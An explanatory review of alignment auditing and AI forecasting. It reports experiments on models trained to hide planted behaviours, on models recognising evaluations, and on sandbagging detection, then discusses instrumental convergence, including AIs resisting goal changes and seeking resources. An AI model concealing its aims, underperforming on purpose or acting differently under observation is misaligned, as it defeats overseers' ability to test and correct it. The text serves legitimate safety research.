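Researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence is that models' representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming, but notes that researchers do not agree on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. The result that has held up best is that different models tend to place the same inputs near each other, but they could still use their representations very differently.

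Models can also have different aims after starting from identical internals, and auditing experiments depend on this.

### Auditors searching for planted behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an aim that a developer had deliberately trained into a model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) recounts that they used a flawed reward model, the component that scores answers during training. The resulting language model pursued high scores by exploiting such flaws, and further training taught it not to disclose this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

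This shows that such an audit can succeed. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate or compare tools, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out audits, so audits can be repeated. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent for a much larger comparison.

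Researchers trained versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of fourteen hidden behaviours. Some versions always flattered the user, others quietly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and others gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two further training methods to make each model less likely to admit to its behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

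The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned one of the 56 models, sometimes with an additional tool, and then submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had sixteen runs.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. All three were black-box tools. An auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor examined the replies. White-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped less. On the easiest group of models they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, and on models with the more effective training against disclosure they slightly lowered it.

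Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tasks, an interpretability tool highlighted features related to the inputs and outputs of competitive programming problems. This was directly relevant, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might have understood the clue, so the ranking of the tools could change as auditors improve.

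In another case, looking inside the models helped. Some models were sceptical about regulation only when it concerned AI. The auditor discovered this in 1 out of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, and in 8 out of 16 using a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features. The tool showed features related to AI governance, which the auditor then asked about. But two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 out of 16.

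The hardest group was the models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the more effective training against disclosure. Their average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training, because such narrow training leaves recognisable traces.

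Some of the black-box tools require the auditor to write the opening words of the model's reply or to run the model outside its usual chat format. Companies need not allow either, so members of the public cannot always carry out these tests. A regulator with this access might learn more than one who had the weights but lacked the staff to analyse them.

### Models that can recognise a test

The behaviours planted in the auditing experiments did not usually depend on whether the model was being tested. But if models can recognise tests, the conditional policies in Santos-Grueiro's theorem become a practical concern. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can recognise them.

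Li and colleagues gave each model 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked it to say which kind each one was. The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), with 1,000 transcripts and nine models, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks as agents. The twelve models in Li and colleagues' study scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

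The newest model in each of the three companies' families had the highest figure, which suggests that tests become easier to recognise as models improve. But each family had only two or three models, and Anthropic's ran from a Haiku model to an Opus model, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and release date.

Li and colleagues also found two problems with the measurements. Every model they tested judged transcripts written by one of the Claude models to be more like real use than those from other systems. Which model had written a transcript accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The wording of the question also affected the results. Using the same questions for every model lowered some figures by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the study. Because of these problems, small differences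 between models in such rankings mean little.

These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. They do not show that a model considers the matter unprompted or acts differently as a result. Models' written reasoning provides some evidence about whether they consider it unprompted. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found remarks about being tested in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. A 2026 Apollo Research study found that OpenAI's o3 had come to reason about the test itself through training for capability alone.

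A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of them. Written reasoning may also omit a model's recognition of a test, because it may not reflect everything that affects the model's answer. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview for this point.

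Access to a model's internals is most useful for finding out whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers can identify a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, suppress it, and rerun the test. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended at least partly on that signal. Several groups have done this. Li and colleagues report that it changed safety-relevant behaviour, including in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

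A model that recognises a test might behave well because evaluators are watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A bad result in an obviously artificial test is therefore also hard to interpret, but ignoring it would be unwise.

### Testing what a system can do and what it will do

Evaluation awareness does less harm to tests of capability than to tests of alignment. If a model proves a new theorem, it was able to prove that theorem, whatever its reason for trying. Evaluators have to check that the proof was not in the training data and that the model did not exploit a fault in the test. After those checks, the proof is enough to show the capability, even if evaluators know nothing about the model's internals.

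Good behaviour in an alignment test proves less than success in a capability test. Alignment is a claim about what a system would do across all the situations it will meet, and the system may have behaved well in the test only because it detected signs of testing. Success in a capability test cannot be faked this way, because a system cannot solve a problem by pretending to be able to solve it.

A failed capability test is much less informative, since a system may do worse than it could, which is usually called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers mainly at the UK AI Security Institute tried to detect it. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the organisers could verify that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally, though they could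 have harmless oddities such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three normal models. Tools that read activations gave some correct warnings, but the harmless oddities also triggered them. The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the underperformer it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

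Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models had been hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Some of the normal models also improved, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still train it on a demonstration and use the higher score, without settling whether it was sandbagging.

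Tests of alignment have no similar remedy. Training a model on examples of good behaviour changes the behaviour the evaluator was trying to measure, and may leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

Using demonstrations to recover hidden abilities also has limits. Taylor and colleagues note that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model withholds to pursue its own goal. Demonstrations from a different test did not work, so evaluators need to know which ability to look for. The game also used tests with clear right answers, whereas much AI research is open-ended and harder to mark. Within these limits, outsiders can establish from a system's outputs alone that it can do a particular piece of research, but not what it would do if it ran the research.

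### Several explanations of one network

If behaviour alone can't show what a system's aims are, an obvious response is to examine its internals. Mechanistic interpretability does this by trying to work out what algorithm a trained network implements. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards always lead to a single answer.

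Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and return 1 if either is true. The network they trained had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

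The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A group matched a step if changing its activations had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard the network implements both.

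Méloux and colleagues had access to every weight and activation, so better access would not have helped. The number of circuit interpretations grew with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, which gives some hope that models with many tasks are less ambiguous. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

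These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues say the problem might not carry over, although they think somebody would have to show why. They also consider the view that having several explanations is harmless as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and shows how to change it. This seems right for XOR, but it is harder to accept if one explanation is that a model follows instructions and another is that it follows them only under observation, because those two make different predictions about situations outside the test. The XOR result does not show that internal evidence would fail to separate them. A narrow question, such as whether a model's activations represent that it is being tested, may have a clear answer even when the question of which complete algorithm the model runs does not.

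Researchers disagree about how much to rely on internal evidence. Evan Hubinger has argued for evaluations in which developers would have to show that they understand their models, not merely that the models pass behavioural tests. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, doubts that interpretability can reliably provide such assurance. Ryan Greenblatt holds that evidence of misalignment has to be behavioural to persuade people.

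Measurements of evaluation awareness support Hubinger's diagnosis, since passing a behavioural test is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test. But the auditing results suggest that his remedy is beyond current methods. White-box tools performed worse than well-designed prompting in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. In the sandbagging game, the team struggled to trust its readings of activations even when they were correct.

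Greenblatt's claim fits how the successful audits worked. When internal features pointed to a model's views on AI regulation, the auditor treated them as a lead and questioned the model until the bias appeared in its answers. A company's board or a court would find those answers meaningful, but probably not a list of active features. This approach is harder to use for behaviour that nobody can safely provoke, because people would see the behaviour only once it caused harm.

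Researchers can combine internal and behavioural evidence by suppressing a model's recognition of a test and then observing what it does. Because the result is behavioural, anyone can judge it without accepting a complete account of how the network works. The method still depends on having found the right direction in the activations, and on the model having no other way to recognise the test.

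## Arguments about predicting a mind greater than ours

Evaluators can test or look inside only systems that already exist, so forecasts about minds greater than ours have to rely on argument. One well-known argument concludes that nobody can make such forecasts.

### The claim that our models will fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called this a singularity because "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than that because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge thought superhuman minds would make the world as different from our past as we are from other animals.

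Vinge had run into this problem as a science fiction writer, when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt, replying, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account.

Even so, Vinge made several forecasts about the singularity and what would follow. He expected it to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he thought competition would defeat any attempt to ban it. He also expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. So he could not consistently claim that everything beyond the singularity is unpredictable. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, which the economist Robin Hanson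 collected, drew a more modest conclusion from the comparison with animals. Other creatures survive alongside people, often at our expense, with crude models of us that capture only what matters to them. We might likewise predict some simple things about minds we cannot understand.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Vinge's claim is most convincing about exact actions. Anyone who could predict every move of IBM's chess program Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital infers that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played better than they did.

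A weak chess player who can't predict a stronger player's moves can still predict who will win. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) illustrates this with an imaginary opponent. For each position, Yudkowsky estimates how likely the former world champion Garry Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast for the computer is the same as his forecast for Kasparov on every turn, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

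Suppose Yudkowsky gives a total probability of 2 per cent on each turn to moves that look like blunders. Kasparov plays such a move only when he has seen something that makes it good. The computer plays one whenever the random number selects it, and the chance of this happening at least once in forty turns is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). So an unexpected move should make Yudkowsky more pessimistic if Kasparov plays it and more optimistic if the computer does.

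In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that he is confident Kasparov will win at chess because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and how good Kasparov is at it. If Yudkowsky could calculate the probability of every possible complete game, his forecasts for the moves would have to agree with his forecast for the result, but nobody can do that calculation.

To predict that Kasparov will win, we need to know his goal as well as his skill. If somebody had secretly paid him to lose, he could use the same skill to lose convincingly. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he can predict the destination but not the turns. A kidnapper might know the streets equally well, and the first few turns would look just as sensible to a stranger. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a serious obstacle to such predictions, because behaviour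 alone does not identify an agent's goal. With Kasparov, we can infer the goal from the rules of chess and from what we know about people who enter tournaments.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that this is not unique to intelligence. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection is correct, and it helps explain why such predictions work. The thermostat keeps correcting the temperature towards a known target, so we do not have to foresee each disturbance.

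It also suggests when they fail. A heater that is too small cannot keep a room at 20°C in a severe frost, and a strong chess player may not beat an opponent who is nearly as strong. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Each game is worth one point, so Kasparov must have won or drawn at least three of the six. Anyone who predicted a Deep Blue win in every game would have been wrong at least half the time.

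No mind can predict some outcomes unless it can intervene along the way. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disc. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disc. A superintelligence could not predict the ball's path much further than that, although it could still play well if it controlled the flippers.

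A chess program also acts in a very small world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. An AI that can act in the wider world is not confined in this way. Somebody who knew its goal might correctly predict that it would succeed and still be badly surprised by how it did so.

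### Three premises about superintelligence

Chalmers's 2010 argument says much less about goals. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
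2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise assumes no defeaters, such as a war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be an AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that an ordinary computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could try to build a device that uses them. The objection would succeed only if something non-physical affected the brain and nobody could reproduce its role. Chalmers considers this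 unlikely but not settled.

His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He admits that evolution may have needed a lot of luck. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, think it may be possible within a decade or less.

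Chalmers bases the second premise partly on the continuing improvement of computer technology, but he also stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence. If the first AI were a simulated brain, a better chip would run the same person faster, and somebody would still have to discover how to make that person more intelligent. A trained network might be easier to improve, for example by making it larger. The second premise may therefore be much more plausible for some designs than for others, although the first does not depend on any particular design.

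The third premise rests on Good's reasoning, so it depends on the size of the gains from one generation to the next. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that Chalmers classes diminishing returns and limits on possible intelligence as structural obstacles, separate from defeaters, though they too could prevent superintelligence. If each improvement made the next one much harder, the premise would be false even though nothing had prevented the machines from using their abilities.

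### Whether the gains would continue

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading philosophical defences do not adequately support this assumption about growth. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* outlines one of his targets, an argument from Chalmers that small gains in design ability might produce large gains in the resulting machines. In Chalmers's example, Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but the difference in what they could design was enormous, since his designs led to computers.

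Thorstad counters with evidence from computer hardware. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. Computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. A 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

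Whether a gain is linear depends on how we measure it. Chess players usually measure strength by Elo rating, where an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises in equal steps. In a more extreme example from Hutter, perfect chess scores 1, and a program's score rises at a steady rate until it reaches 1. If we instead measure the program by 1/(1 − score), the result is 10 at a score of 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and infinite at 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, and nobody would call the program's progress an explosion. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, assumes that there is some reasonable scale on which to measure intelligence.

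Hardware trends also leave out the feedback that Good had in mind. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of ability, as the chess evidence suggests, but each gain shortens the time to the next doubling by a tenth. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next ones take 1.8 years, 1.62 years and so on, and ability rises faster and faster despite the diminishing returns on hardware. Better chess programs did not speed up chip design, so we cannot use their history to estimate how strong such feedback would be.

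Thorstad can accept this and still ask for evidence that the feedback would be strong enough. His argument leaves the third premise possible but unproven, which seems right. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to slow growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when. Such a curve is compatible with an intelligence explosion because, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue, an explosion only requires machines to improve until they vastly outperform humans, which they could do before levelling off.

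### Means that serve almost any goal

Chalmers's argument predicts that superintelligence will exist but not what it will do. The instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to predict some of its behaviour without knowing its goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2014 book. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists the usual examples: most goals are easier to achieve if the agent continues to exist, keeps the same goal and acquires resources. Similarly, a driver starting a long journey will probably want fuel, whatever the destination.

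The thesis is useful because it does not depend on how the agent was built. Bostrom inferred from it that creating superintelligence would by default lead to an existential catastrophe, since an AI with almost any goal might seek resources that people need.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined an agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires and asked whether rationality would make some choices more likely than others. He found that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He concluded that these biases give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best.

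A small calculation illustrates the first and third biases. Suppose Sia gives every outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1, and she has three options. Two of them each lead to one certain outcome. The third leads to one of two further outcomes, depending on a coin toss, so its expected value is the average of those two outcomes' values.

| Sia's other option | How often she prefers it | How often she prefers each certain outcome |
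|---|---|---|
| A coin decides between two further outcomes | 29.2% | 35.4% |
| Sia decides between them later | 50% | 25% |

Averaging makes a very high value less likely, so the coin toss is the best option less than a third of the time. If Sia can choose for herself, the option contains two of the four possible outcomes, so it has an even chance of containing her favourite.

Acquiring power usually gives an agent more choices but also makes its future less predictable, so one of the two biases favours acquiring power and the other disfavours it. When critics pressed Gallow on this, he replied, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out in your particular decision."

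One possible reply is that nobody will give an AI random desires. Developers train systems to complete useful tasks, and many of those tasks are easier with more money, computing power or access. This reply makes the thesis more plausible for the systems companies actually build, but less general, because the prediction now depends on facts about training.

The same thing happens in a dispute over whether agents would preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to do so. It requires them to take suitable means to the goals they have, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it is hard to say when the agent acted irrationally. A critic quoted in an online discussion of the paper replied that developers will probably build AIs that judge every future state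 by the values the AIs have now. Such an AI would resist a change of goal because the resulting future would be worse by its current values. The critic expects AIs like this because people roughly judge the future this way and existing AIs seem to do so somewhat. Both sides could be right, since the paper's claim is about what rationality requires and the critic's is about what developers will build.

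Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. It might mean that the action makes the goal more probable, or that it suits the goal in some other way. He argues that neither account supports the dangerous version of the thesis. A chess program might raise its chance of winning very slightly by seizing a power station, but it does not follow that doing so is its best option.

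Hutter has a different reason for expecting AIs to seek resources. Suppose many software agents with varied goals copy themselves and compete for computing power. Those that seek more computing power will tend to get it and make more copies, so after a while most agents will be resource-seekers. This prediction doesn't depend on resource-seeking being rational for most goals, but it does require a population of competing agents. Hutter says that a tightly regulated society or a single collective mind could be quite different.

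### What outsiders and participants would see

Even a correct forecast might be hard to confirm. Hutter imagines a society of intelligent software inside computers that keep getting more powerful, and compares what its members (participants) would notice with what ordinary humans (outsiders) would.

In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers. Outsiders could hardly miss this, because they would soon be competing with the machines for resources. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a more and more efficient computer. Outsiders might at first record what happens inside and replay it slowly. If the software society ran a thousand times faster than ours, one day's recording would take a thousand days to watch at human speed. Eventually their equipment would no longer keep up, and they could measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter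 compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

The activity might also look like noise. The software agents would have good reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory. Any remaining pattern in data allows further compression, so data compressed as far as possible has no visible pattern left. An outsider who cannot decode it cannot distinguish it from random noise.

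The participants might notice nothing unusual either. If the computers sped up everybody and their surroundings equally, a day would feel as long as before. The participants could detect the change only by looking at the outside world, where everything would seem to slow down. If the extra computing power went into creating more individuals instead, no individual would become faster or more intelligent. Hutter allows that the group might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he does not think larger groups necessarily make better decisions.

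Like Chalmers, Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Vinge had similarly distinguished a mind that only thinks faster than ours from one that thinks better. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of its own time.

How much thinking faster helps depends on the task. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and a faster player cannot improve on it. A perfect strategy for chess also exists, but finding it by searching every line of play would take far too much computation, so a faster computer that searches further will usually play better. In many real situations, a lack of information limits a fast thinker more than a lack of time. A scientist who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

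Hutter also considers whether there is a limit to intelligence. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it on a scale from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible value, but no computer can fully implement it. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the limit, but cannot rule it out. If we were, an AI might be much faster than us, but we could still understand its actions by replaying them slowly.

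Hutter's account of outsiders works best for a society that has little to do with the rest of the world. Encrypted messages between banks look like noise, but people can still see whether the money arrives. Hutter says that robots in real factories would have to build the better computers, using designs from the software agents. Outsiders could count those computers and measure what they produce, even if they could not understand the reasoning behind the designs. They could also see the results of an explosion if it produced new medicines or weapons. If it stayed inside the computers, however, they might have no way to tell it from a very fast machine doing nothing of interest.

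### Past cases or underlying causes

In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson called Hutter's paper the best response to Chalmers apart from his own. Hanson had already spent years arguing with Yudkowsky about how to forecast an unprecedented event. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that exchange.

Hanson preferred to start from concepts that had already worked on past cases, especially economic growth. Forecasters often call this the outside view. It guards against persuasive stories because forecasters have to start with what usually happened and can't just choose the most exciting mechanism. In Yudkowsky's reconstruction of the argument, billions of people have long been making discoveries and reinvesting the proceeds, and the result has been roughly exponential growth. On this view, one new AI would contribute very little compared with the whole economy,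 and there is no obvious reason for growth to change its pattern when chips replace brains.

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasters should look for the causes of a past pattern and ask whether they will still operate. He draws a parallel with the Lucas critique in economics, a warning that relationships in past data may break down when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour. In his view, AI changes a condition that held throughout the history of economic growth, which is that people could use discoveries to build better tools but not to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

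Each method has a weakness. Forecasters who extrapolate have to decide which past cases are similar, and the Industrial Revolution leads to a very different forecast from the introduction of the spreadsheet. Forecasters who reason from causes can leave one out and never discover the mistake, because the event has not happened yet.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both use a mixture of causal models and inference from past cases. Hanson uses equations for an economy in which computers can do skilled human work to forecast a much shorter economic doubling time. This is a causal model, although Yudkowsky objects that it leaves out minds more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky, in turn, draws an inference from human evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently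 did not require exponentially more evolutionary work. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified".

To make progress, he proposes using both methods. Everyone should write down how much further improvement they think each improvement brings, then say which values the historical record rules out. This seems better than choosing between the methods, because history then limits the causal models, and the models show which features of the past have to continue.

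### What each prediction assumes

Several of these predictions require no knowledge of an AI's architecture, but they still depend on assumptions about its goals and competence. Some are much easier to check than others.

| Prediction | Assumption about goals | Assumption about competence |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker minds will not foresee its exact actions | It pursues some goal consistently | It is better than the forecaster at a task where nobody knows the perfect strategy |
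| It will achieve a particular result | We know that it wants that result | It is stronger than its opposition and can correct its mistakes |
| Superintelligence will follow human-level AI | Nobody able to stop the process, human or machine, chooses to | Gains in design ability do not shrink too quickly |
| It will seek resources and resist changes to its goals | Its goals are ones that these things would serve, and it judges the future by its present values | It can plan ahead and acquire resources at an acceptable risk |
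| Most AIs will eventually be resource-seekers | Goals vary, and the AIs that seek resources make more copies | They can compete and copy themselves without effective control |

The safest prediction is probably that we will not foresee an AI's exact actions, but this does little to help us prepare. Predicting the result would be far more useful, but we would need to know the AI's goal. Tests reveal competence better than goals, so we could become very confident that an AI will achieve its goal while remaining unsure what the goal is.

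Hutter's prediction about competition avoids this difficulty because it does not require us to know any particular AI's goals. It would apply to thousands of independently owned systems that could buy computing power and copy themselves, but not to one company that runs identical copies and decides how many there should be. An outsider could often tell which situation we are in from ownership records, contracts and purchases of computing power, without examining the inside of any AI.

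## Growth models and what their curves conceal

Chalmers's case for superintelligence works only if the gains in design ability do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Economists have equations for a similar problem, in which researchers produce ideas and each new idea is harder to find than the last. Several recent papers count AI systems among the researchers in these equations. We can then calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for an intelligence explosion, and how much an observer could learn about its strength from a graph of progress.

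### From research labour to an accelerating curve

GovAI uses a model with two quantities. A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power ("compute"). E is the amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the increase in A per unit of time. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1 and the staff stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

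Full automation changes this because the software now does the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Writing kA for E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is the constant k^λ. The proportional growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β), which rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

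GovAI takes its exponents from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill of past progress in three subfields of AI. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. GovAI starts from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. The next doublings would take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. After about 17 months, A would have risen about 370-fold and progress would be ten times as fast as today.

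The doubling times in this series never add up to more than about 19 months, however many terms we include. The equation therefore has a mathematical singularity two months after the tenfold acceleration.

GovAI's calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. It also assumes that E stays proportional to A when better software makes researchers more capable instead of more numerous, an assumption GovAI calls potentially questionable.

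### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three subfields. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value with that probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which progress would not accelerate.

The forecast would also change a great deal if r were only slightly above 1. If λ were 1.11 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be about 1.1. By the same formula, the tenfold acceleration would then take about five years, and software would have to become ten billion times better in that time. GovAI expects physical limits to push r below 1 eventually, and that could easily happen before software improved that much.

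The central value of λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72. Progress still accelerates, because that depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them, which is now smaller, so the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

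GovAI gives several reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong. AI companies' compute grew rapidly over the period studied, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from more chips. The transformer, for example, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute but fairly small ones at low levels. If compute stopped growing, r might be lower than the historical data suggest. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people named on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction. No one has tested such equations at the growth rates of an intelligence explosion, and economists have checked them mostly against growth of a few per cent a year.

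People still do much of the research, so GovAI's fully automated case does not describe the present. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the transition by adding up feedback loops. One loop runs directly from existing software to the discovery of further improvements, and is usually weak because ideas get harder to find. In the other, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with research. Each loop's strength is the percentage change in the rate of discovery that follows from a 1 per cent improvement in software. If the strengths add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without growth in staff or compute. In GovAI's automated case, the first loop contributes 1 − β = −0.01 and the second contributes λ = 1.40, for a total of 1.39.

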